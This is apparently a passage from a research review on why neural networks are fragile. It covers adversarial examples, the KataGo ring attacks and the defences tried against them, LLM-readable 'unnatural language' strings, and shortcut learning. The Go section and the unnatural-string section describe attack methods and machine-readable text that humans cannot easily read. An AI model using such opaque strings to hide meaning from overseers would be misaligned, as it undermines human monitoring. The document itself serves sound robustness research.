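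Frei and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, every solution that training can approach once the loss is low enough is accurate on new data but fragile, even though training does not always reach the smallest possible weights. With d inputs and k clusters, an attack of size proportional to √(d/k) is enough to fool these networks, whereas the robust network withstands attacks of size proportional to √d. Making the network wider does not help. The same attack direction, with its sign flipped where necessary, works for almost every example and for every network that training can approach in this way. Researchers have observed both effects in real image classifiers, but the theorem covers only shallow networks and data with this cluster structure.

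### A different activation function can reverse the preference

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied nearly the same problem and changed how each hidden unit responds. Their version multiplies the ordinary ReLU response by

cosᵖ⁻¹(x, w),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input x and the unit's weights w. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and a larger p penalises units that do not point towards the input.

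In the example with 100 clusters, the cosine between a cluster centre and the average of its class is 1/√50, or about 0.14. With p = 3, a neuron that points in the average direction keeps only 2 per cent of its response, while one that points straight at a cluster keeps all of it. This difference favours learning the clusters separately, which increases the size of the smallest successful attack from about 10 units to about 71.

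Min and Vidal proved how robust the two kinds of classifier are, but only conjectured that training produces them when the initial weights are small enough. A partial analysis and a simulation with ten clusters support the conjecture. On real data, they trained shallow networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and to sort photographs into ten artificial groups using features from a pretrained network. Larger values of p made the networks more robust without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. However, the networks had not learned a separate unit for every digit, so something else must explain the gain on digits.

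Adversarial training also has implicit biases. In the linear example at the start of this section, the largest shift an attacker can cause is the limit per pixel times the sum of the absolute weights. Keeping that sum small would limit the shift, but gradient descent favours a small sum of squared weights, even when training on attacked examples. Frank, Srebro and colleagues show in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Robust ML* that the choice of optimiser can change this bias. Writing each weight as the difference of two squares also changes it, although the classifier can still represent the same functions.

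### Small filters and fine-grained attacks

A network's architecture influences which patterns an attack uses. Adversarial changes to images often look like fine-grained noise, with much of their energy in high frequencies. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) attribute this partly to the small filters, or kernels, of convolutional networks. They trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with kernels from 3 pixels wide to the full image width of 32. Attacks on networks with smaller kernels had more of their energy in high frequencies, and greater depth strengthened the effect.

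Caro and colleagues explain this with the uncertainty principle for waves, under which a filter that is narrow in space must respond to a wide range of frequencies. A single-pixel filter, for instance, passes every frequency equally, while one that averages the whole picture keeps only its overall brightness. They prove the effect of kernel size for linear convolutional networks and rely on experiments for the rest.

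They also hid a faint pattern for each class in the training and test images, in one frequency band at a time, to see which networks would use it. These are the accuracies of the deeper linear networks:

| Type of layer | No hidden pattern | Low frequency | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels as large as the image | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small windows, different weights at each position | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
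| Small kernels, same weights at every position | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

All three networks could use the low-frequency pattern, but only the one with small shared kernels made much use of the others. The patterns had different strengths in the three bands, so the results are comparable only within a column. Small windows without shared weights helped only a little, which suggests that sharing weights across positions matters too.

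The high-frequency tendency still depends on the data. Convolutional networks with small kernels did not show it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which contain little useful fine detail. On ImageNet, attacks on purely convolutional networks used higher frequencies than attacks on vision transformers, and attacks on transformers with larger image patches used lower frequencies. These results are consistent with the spectral bias described earlier, because a convolutional network may respond most to low frequencies and still use more high-frequency detail than a transformer does.

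### Where the explanations compete

The main disagreement is about where fragility comes from. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the data contains fragile features, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer. Min and Vidal's results also make it hard to attribute all fragility to the data, because networks trained on the same data were fragile or robust depending on their activation function.

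The experiment with mislabelled images shows that attacks contain information about the classes, but the accounts of Ilyas and colleagues and of Gorton and Lewis both predict this. The result would favour Ilyas and colleagues if interference were only a quirk in how one network stores its features, since such a quirk should teach another network nothing about real pictures. Gorton and Lewis reply that the attacks consist of interfering combinations of useful features, so a new network can learn from them. The interference itself could also carry over if networks trained on similar data arrange their features similarly, as Stevinson and colleagues found.

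Frei and colleagues' theorem is more of a problem for the suggestion, which Gorton and Lewis take seriously, that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. The clusters in the theorem are almost at right angles, and the network can have any number of hidden units. It has plenty of room to keep the clusters apart, but training still leads to a fragile solution. This fits better with Stevinson and colleagues' weaker claim that superposition is one sufficient cause.

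The accounts otherwise fit together. The averaging network relies on a direction that predicts the class almost perfectly but that a small change can reverse, which is what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature. The data also contain robust features, the individual clusters, and the implicit bias of training determines which kind the network learns. Small kernels likewise make some predictive patterns easier to learn than others. In all of these cases, tiny changes to the input add up. Stevinson and colleagues trace this explanation to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, and add that the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

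Which defence would work depends on why the network is fragile. If the main reason is that it has too little room for its features, a wider layer should help. In the setting Frei and colleagues studied, a wider layer would not help, but a different activation function might. Neither change would be enough if the task could not be done accurately without fragile features.

### Text that looks like gibberish

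An adversarial image looks normal to people but leads a model to the wrong answer. Something like the reverse also happens, because language models can use text that looks meaningless to people. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied computer-generated strings that read as a jumble of word fragments, symbols and code, but that language models can translate back into an ordinary sentence. One string stands for a sentence about a company's share price rising by 20 per cent. It still contains "stock", "price" and "20%", mixed with a lot of irrelevant text, but has no obvious word for the rise.

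The researchers replaced short passages with such strings and asked models questions about the passages in normal English. One set of passages described invented people, companies and events, so that models could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 easy arithmetic problems. As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of each original passage and inserted special characters. The table gives average accuracy for the two models used to create the strings and for five others, including GPT-4o.

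| Passages | Models | Original | Shuffled | Unnatural string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Used to create the strings | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | Used to create the strings | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | Others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The strings carried meaning that other models could use, much as adversarial images transfer between classifiers. Models that had not been trained to be helpful assistants could also use it. After seeing eight worked examples in normal English, two such models correctly answered 38 and 42 per cent of the arithmetic problems from the strings, compared with 71 and 87 per cent from the originals.

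A model can answer many questions about invented facts by finding the right keyword, so the arithmetic problems test comprehension better. The larger drop on arithmetic suggests that the strings preserve individual words and numbers better than the relations between them. Duan and colleagues conclude from further analysis that the models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. The strings are therefore less mysterious than non-robust features in images, because a patient reader can still see much of what the models use.

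### Learning from unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, after replacing the instructions, but not the answers, with unnatural versions. They compared each model's replies with those of a copy trained on the readable instructions. A win rate of 50 per cent means the two did equally well. The win rates were 49.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B, 47.1 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2 per cent for Llama-3-70B.

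Equal performance doesn't prove that the models learned much from the strings, because the readable answers may have taught them most of what they needed. The controls help to judge this. On a set of common-sense questions, the models had the following accuracy after each kind of training:

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 53.0% | 59.9% | 74.8% |
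| Unnatural | 57.9% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| Random tokens | 56.9% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| None | 60.4% | 49.5% | 55.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, leaving out the instructions worked best on this test, so its results provide little evidence about whether it understood the strings. For the other two models, unnatural instructions worked better than random tokens or none, although the advantage over random tokens was small for the largest model. The question-answering results are therefore stronger evidence of comprehension than the fine-tuning results.

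### Sentences that models call nonsense

Models can be stricter than people when judging whether a sentence makes sense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five datasets that researchers use as examples of impossible or meaningless language. Crowd workers and two small language models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rated each sentence from 1 (nonsense) to 7 (makes sense). The models also wrote a short context in which each sentence might make sense, and then both people and models rated the sentences again.

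Without a context, people gave the sentences an average rating of about 3.9, close to the middle of the scale. The models rated them as much less sensible, with Llama most often giving a 1 and Phi a 2. With a context written by either model, the average human rating rose to about 5.3 or 5.4. Both people who rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" at first called it nonsense, but changed their minds after reading about lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run, or about a storm that could bring objects to life. Neither model wrote a context that made "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall" sensible.

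The procedure may partly explain the gap between people and models. People rated each sentence alone and then in context before moving on to the next, so they may have started to imagine contexts of their own, while the models received each request separately. People also agreed only weakly with one another, and larger models might give different ratings.

The models that gave the low ratings also wrote contexts that convinced people, so the ratings do not show that the models could not interpret the sentences. When rating a sentence, they may have judged mainly how unusual it was, without looking for a situation that would explain it. Developers who use such ratings to clean training data could discard metaphors and other unusual sentences that make sense in context.

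## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents?

The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any person, yet they lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat. This opponent can only make legal moves, unlike an attacker who can slightly change every pixel of an image. It wins by leading the programs into positions with a large loop of stones, a rare shape that they evaluate incorrectly. The two main causes researchers have considered are the architecture of the programs' networks and their training through play against themselves.

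### The loop attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. A cyclic group links back to itself in a ring, usually around enemy stones.

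KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches by trying out sequences of these moves and evaluating the resulting positions. Much of its strength depends on the number of search steps per move. KataGo trained through self-play, playing huge numbers of games against itself, and its network learned to predict the winner and the moves the search ranked highest.

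*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo's strongest 2022 network. This adversary could query the network but had no access to its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers added a fixed rule to prevent this, a new adversary learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes with circular groups of stones.

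The adversary places a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. A human player would capture the small group inside first.

KataGo lost 97 per cent of its games to this adversary when it used 4,096 search steps per move, and still lost 72 per cent when it used 10 million. Estimates in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) imply that KataGo's rating at 4,096 steps was about 5,120, compared with 3,877 for the highest human rating on record.

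The adversary plays Go badly. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, a team member who is a novice beat it convincingly. Another member, an expert, learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat strong programs without computer help. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that such programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

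### A counting rule that fails on rings

Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Because convolutional layers work locally, a network needs many of them to assess a large group. A simple method is to pass a running total from each stone to the next, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

Suppose 12 stones form a line and each has one liberty of its own. Each stone eventually receives counts from its two sides that add up to 11, and adding its own liberty gives the correct total of 12. If the same stones form a ring, the counts keep going around it and include the same liberties again. After 24 rounds, each stone has received a count of 24 from each side, which makes 49 with its own liberty. A network that uses this method would greatly overestimate the safety of a ring.

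A correct method has to keep track of which stones it has already counted, which takes more memory. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so training would do little to teach the network the correct method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and cause no trouble.

The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement consistently disappeared. This shows that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that the network miscounts liberties. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network may instead count the same eye several times. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training data, so a network that overcounted eyes would be very confident that the ring was safe.

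### Practice against an identical opponent

Self-play may also explain these losses. Idealised versions of it provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program trains only on the positions that it and its copy tend to create. If both wrongly evaluate large rings of stones as safe from capture, neither has a reason to attack one, so self-play never corrects the mistake.

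These explanations are compatible, since Wu's account also depends on rings being rare. A participant in the 2023 discussion combined them to predict what would happen if KataGo trained against an adversary. If the network couldn't recognise rings in general but could learn to avoid them in one corner, the adversary would move to another corner. The network would then learn to avoid rings there and forget to avoid them in the first corner, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely.

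### Three attempts to fix KataGo

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: KataGo's own additional training on known attack positions, repeated training against new adversaries, and a program with a different architecture. The table gives the results against adversaries that learned to beat each one. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary and its target.

| Target | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative training computation |
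|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on attack positions | Fine-tuned | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers began the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that contained the attack. The original adversary stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning it raised its win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. They do not give the number of search steps for that figure, so the rates in the table are easier to interpret.

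The developers then added positions from two of the new adversaries. One of these had been winning 65 per cent of games at 4,096 steps, and its win rate fell to 3 per cent. The researchers responded by fine-tuning another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. This is the adversary listed in the table as beating the May 2024 network.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it trained on, at 256 search steps. It generally kept beating the earlier adversaries as well, so the predicted forgetting did not occur, probably because the training data still included games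 from all earlier rounds.

However, what KataGo learned did not transfer well to new rings. The adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person would see these as the same trick, and anyone who could beat one version could almost certainly beat the others. The separately trained adversary also found a ring attack, although it had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. Its win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 steps to 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence offered some protection. The last adversary in the series still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 steps.

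Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run. They suggest that a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually make a program robust.

### A transformer makes the same mistake

The third defence tested the convolution explanation directly. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board in a single layer. They trained it from random weights on games it played against itself, so it couldn't have copied the weakness from a convolutional program. It won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that with 65,536 search steps it is slightly stronger than the best humans.

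At that setting, the transformer lost 78 per cent of its games to a fine-tuned version of the original adversary. Even without fine-tuning, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 steps, which is surprising because it loses to amateurs. The fine-tuning alone took less computation than training the transformer, but the adversary's total training took far more, partly because the transformer was trained only briefly.

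A small convolutional network trained in much the same way was also highly vulnerable to the adversary that beat the transformer. Both programs became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional network was more vulnerable than the transformer at the same playing strength, which suggests that the transformer may be slightly more robust.

The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to follow a long ring, so Tseng and colleagues built a ring on an 11 by 11 board, where there is less to follow. Black was winning, but with 512 search steps the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might still do better.

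The transformer also fails, so a network can have this weakness without convolutions. Convolutions may still contribute to KataGo's failure, because different networks can fail for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, but the transformer's failure does not establish it as the cause, because the two kinds of program also shared the same input features, search method and training by gradient descent.

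A transformer might also learn Wu's faulty counting method, even though it has access to the whole board. The method is simpler than the correct one and gives the same answer in nearly all games, so a learner with a simplicity bias could learn it regardless of architecture. This would explain why both networks share the weakness, but nobody in these studies located such a method inside either network.

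### Networks that learned from human games

Networks trained without self-play give better evidence about the cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on a million games between strong human players. One is purely convolutional, and the other alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's estimated probability of success was 70.4 per cent for the convolutional network and 23.9 per cent for the mixed one.

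The convolutional network had the weakness without ever having played against itself, so self-play is not necessary for it. Human games may have the same flaw as self-play games, since large rings in danger are rare in both. According to Wu, they are so unusual in professional play that a notable case tends to make the Go news. A shortage of examples is therefore a more likely common cause than self-play itself.

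The same comparison suggests that architecture still matters, because both networks learned from the same games. But the mixed network was also the stronger player, and Ju and colleagues tested it on games that an adversary had played against KataGo. An adversary trained against the mixed network might have won much more often, as adversaries trained against each of KataGo's defences did.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

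More search can show how far ahead a program must look to detect a mistake, but not what caused it. Search corrects an error only if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. In a ring attack, the program can make the decisive mistake many moves before the capture, so the adversary can keep the danger beyond the moves the program searches.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings, in which the danger is far fewer moves away. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000. The expert who reproduced the attacks by hand succeeded with this one when KataGo used a single search step, but failed at 256 and 512.

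Researchers could test the role of self-play better by keeping KataGo's convolutional network and training it against a varied population of programs, including some that specialise in finding weaknesses. If new adversaries then failed to find a ring attack, the lack of variety in self-play would look like an important cause of the vulnerability. Training against varied opponents would also change how many rings the network sees, so a fair comparison would need a self-play program that sees equally many. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, found that choosing opponents and environments together made programs more robust in laser tag and car racing, but did not test Go.

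Researchers could test the role of representation by adding an input that gives each group's true number of liberties, or marks stones that belong to a ring. An improvement without any change in the training games would suggest that the network has trouble computing these properties itself. A failure would be harder to interpret, because networks don't always use their inputs. KataGo already has an input that marks captures forbidden by the repetition rule, and it still gave away the two stones.

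### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The most recent detailed win rates here are from 2024 and are for a KataGo network released that May. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing the same month. In a later, undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. The improvement came from adding many more examples. Rare combinations of ring size, eyes and liberties still cause errors, and Wu calls the underlying research problem "still unsolved".

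KataGo has since adopted transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list support for training them as experimental. Later that year, *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported that KataGo's new transformer networks were significantly stronger at about the same speed and made fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It gives no results for ring positions. The 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that the new architecture has removed the vulnerability, but the transformer it tested was much weaker and had no special training on ring positions, so the experiment doesn't show how the new networks would do against a new adversary.

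## What happens to learned shortcuts when the environment changes?

KataGo's mistake about rings did little harm until an adversary began to build them. A change in the environment can expose a mistake even without an adversary. Suppose a network learns to tell water birds from land birds using photographs in which most water birds have water behind them. It can get most answers right using only the background, but it will then misclassify a duck standing in a field. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other conditions where the task is the same.

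### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes each feature by its predictivity and its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. A network is biased to the extent that it relies on an available feature more than the feature's predictivity justifies.

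They measured this bias with artificial data. Each example had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, whose signs matched the label with chosen frequencies. The researchers multiplied each number by a factor, spread it across 100 inputs in a random direction, and added the two results together. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts. They then calculated

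shortcut bias = reliance of the trained network − reliance of the ideal classifier,

where reliance is how much more closely the answers follow the shortcut than the core feature. The subtraction is necessary because even the ideal classifier makes some use of the shortcut.

When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut's factor was 64 times as large, they relied on it too much even though it was right only 85 per cent of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Networks with linear units had little bias, while those with ReLU or another common activation function had more. This fits Teney and colleagues' finding that changing the activation function can change which of two competing features a network uses.

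Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for very wide two-layer ReLU networks: the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is the feature's availability factor and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ = 1.04, so the less accurate feature has more influence once its factor is about 1.24 times as large. In linear networks, availability makes no difference. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

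A feature in an image can become more available by covering more pixels. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the colour of a large circle when the colour of a smaller square was a better guide to the label. This may help explain why networks so readily use backgrounds, or textures that cover a whole object. In a test with photographs of birds, the bird determined the label 99 per cent of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier.

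Hermann and colleagues also changed the backgrounds directly. Accuracy on the mismatched birds rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. These experiments matter because the earlier result alone would make availability little more than a name for whatever predictivity doesn't explain.

### Ignoring everything except the simplest feature

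Earlier experiments had shown that a network can rely entirely on one feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied simplicity bias using features of known complexity. In one dataset, each example had 50 numbers, and a single threshold on one of them was enough to classify every example. Each of the other 49 also determined the label exactly, but the two classes alternated in five bands, so a network needed four thresholds to classify examples by any one of them.

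After training the networks, the researchers shuffled some of the numbers between examples to see which ones mattered. The networks did no better than guessing when the simple number was shuffled, but shuffling all 49 others had no effect on their answers and hardly any on their confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. When the researchers removed the simple number, networks learned the bands perfectly from the same number of examples, so a lack of data or capacity can't explain why the networks had ignored the bands before.

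An image version placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks 95.4 per cent of the time when it had to rely on the photograph. Using the digit also made the classifiers easy to attack, because slightly changing it could reverse the answer while leaving the photograph almost untouched.

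The networks preferred the simple feature even when this lowered ordinary test accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100 per cent. The networks memorised most of the exceptions, reaching 98 to 99.9 per cent on the training data, but scored only about 95 per cent on new examples. Trying many learning rates and other settings didn't help. On these datasets, neither adversarial training nor combining several networks made them use the complex features.

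Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such evidence of simplicity bias comes from partly artificial data because there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Real photographs rarely divide into separate blocks that each determine the label. The experiments show that the bias can be extreme, but not how often this happens in real data.

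### When a better rule is worth its length

More training data sometimes leads a network to give up a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has to state a rule and then correct the rule's errors, so its expected length for N examples is

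(bits to state the rule) + N × (bits per example to correct it).

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and errs on 10 per cent of examples. Correcting it costs

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits per example.

An exact rule takes 200 bits to state and needs no corrections. The shortcut and its corrections take about 67 bits with 100 examples and 489 bits with 1,000. The exact rule becomes the shorter description after about 384 examples. But if the shortcut never errs in training, as with the digits above the cars and trucks, its description stays at 20 bits however large the dataset gets, and a learner that selects the shortest description will always keep it.

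Marty and colleagues tested the account on small networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, while its colour did so 75 per cent of the time. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and networks trained on more examples relied on shape.

A second experiment shows that more data can also make a network less robust. The researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85 per cent of the time. They also added a watermark to the edge of each picture, drawn from one of two sets of 50 patterns. The set determined which colour went with which label, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could predict even the flipped labels from watermark and colour. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to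 the watermarks, which would be useless if new patterns appeared. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a robust rule.

To estimate how many bits a rule takes, the researchers trained networks on data in which only the relevant feature was informative, then added up the extra prediction loss the networks incurred while still learning. A rule that a network learns from few examples counts as short. They used these estimates to predict how much data a network would need before it switched features, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switching points. Networks switched earlier when the colour was made less reliable and later when watermark patterns were added. However, real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

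The account predicts which features a network will rely on, using estimates from networks of the same kind that learned each feature separately. It therefore does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The researchers tested it only on small fully connected networks and on features they could separate cleanly.

The account may also explain the results on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset. The simple feature there is uninformative for a tenth of the examples and determines the label for the rest, so correcting its errors takes only 0.1 bits per example on average. If a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, it shortens the total description only after 10,000 examples. A dataset can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the complex rule when the simple feature is absent, but far too small to make it switch to that rule when the simple feature is present. Neither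 paper tests whether those networks would have switched with more data.

### When a stronger shortcut helps

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) found that some small transformers were less likely to abandon a shortcut when it was less reliable, even though they should have had more reason to. The models received five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to say whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied how often this gave the right answer in training and tested the models on 2,048 examples for which it was always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 runs got every test example right at some point in training.

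| Shortcut is right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

When the shortcut is right only 50 per cent of the time, it is useless, and the true rule would shorten the description of the labels the most. Encoding the labels of the 16,384 training examples would take 16,384 bits by guessing, compared with about 7,700 bits using a shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time. The two-layer models still failed to find the rule, so the shortest description may be hard for gradient descent to reach.

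Chou and Hoang suggest that learning a shortcut well helps a model move past it. Once the model gets most examples right, those examples produce hardly any gradient, and the exceptions can dominate training. In two-layer models trained on data where the shortcut held for 90 per cent of examples, exceptions produced about 17 times as much gradient as an equal number of ordinary examples. Ordinary examples were nine times as common, so the exceptions needed a ratio of 9 just to balance them. The one-layer models that never stopped relying on the shortcut had a ratio of 8.8, just below that. A second layer may make the difference by letting a model learn the true rule without first unlearning the shortcut.

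Another possibility is that models learn part of the true rule from the shortcut. A model has to recognise odd numbers to tell whether a sum is odd, and the shortcut requires it to do so for one number. When the shortcut was right 90 per cent of the time, a measure of how well the attention heads separated odd from even numbers reached 0.80 in the two-layer models and 0.74 in the trapped one-layer models, out of a possible 0.87. When the shortcut was right 50 per cent of the time, the measure was only 0.29 in the two-layer models. Results from a variant of the task also fit this explanation. The label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. The two-layer models succeeded in 28 of 30 runs when the shortcut was right 15 per cent of the time and in 27 when it was right half the time, but in none when it was right a third of the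 time, the rate expected by chance. A shortcut that is right less often than chance still carries information about the label. Chou and Hoang did not run the interventions that could separate these explanations.

The benefit of imbalance also has clear limits:

- One-layer models generally did worse when the shortcut was right 90 per cent of the time than when it was right less often.
- With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer models reached a perfect score at 90 per cent, but 15 of them later fell back towards the shortcut.
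- When the label was the sum's remainder after division by three and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, the best two-layer setup succeeded in only 8 of 30 runs. A one-layer setup succeeded in 15.
- When the numbers went up only to 10, the models with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs even at 50 per cent, so they didn't need the imbalance.

Practitioners often balance their data to discourage shortcuts, for instance by discarding some majority examples. The study gives reason to check whether balancing helps in a given case, but it did not compare such methods directly.

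### Equally accurate models that diverge after a shift

The 30 runs in each setup differed only in their random seeds. In the two-layer setup at 90 per cent, the models' final accuracy averaged 99.2 per cent on examples that the shortcut gets right. Testing only on such examples could not have distinguished the 23 models that found the true rule from the seven that did not. The first section described this underspecification in copies of BERT, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a problem for the whole field.

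A test set with the same mixture as the training data would have revealed the problem here, because a model that relied entirely on the shortcut would score about 90 per cent. Underspecification is hardest to detect when the available data contain no exceptions to the shortcut.

Training several copies and checking whether they agree is a useful test, but it can miss a shared shortcut. All four of Shah and colleagues' image classifiers relied on the digit, so they would have agreed on a picture of a truck below a zero, and all misclassified the truck. Runs diverge when the bias towards one solution is weak enough for chance to affect which solution they learn, but when the bias is strong, they can all fail in the same way. Only data in which the features conflict will reveal that failure.

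### Models trained on the past

Environments can also change slowly. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compares how well different architectures cope with this. One of its datasets contains 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, which the networks had to label as male or female. For each year, the researchers trained networks on all the portraits up to that year, then tested them on other portraits from the same year and on portraits from all later years. The table gives averages over all training periods.

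| Network | Weights | Accuracy, same year | Accuracy, later years | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 98,000 | 69% | 62.3% | 7.1 |
| Fully connected, large | 2.1 million | 85% | 72.7% | 12.2 |
| Convolutional, small | 94,000 | 87% | 74.7% | 12.3 |
| Convolutional, large | 2.1 million | 93% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Vision transformer, small | 75,000 | 74% | 64.6% | 9.6 |
| Vision transformer, large | 2.2 million | 68% | 60.3% | 8.0 |

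Holzinger and Colletti conclude that a strong architectural bias leads a network to use local details that separate the classes well in one period but soon stop doing so. Convolutional networks and the closely related ResNets did lose the most percentage points of accuracy, but they remained the most accurate on later years. The small fully connected network had less to lose because it started closer to the roughly 50 per cent accuracy of guessing. It lost about 37 per cent of its advantage over guessing, compared with about 32 per cent for the large convolutional network.

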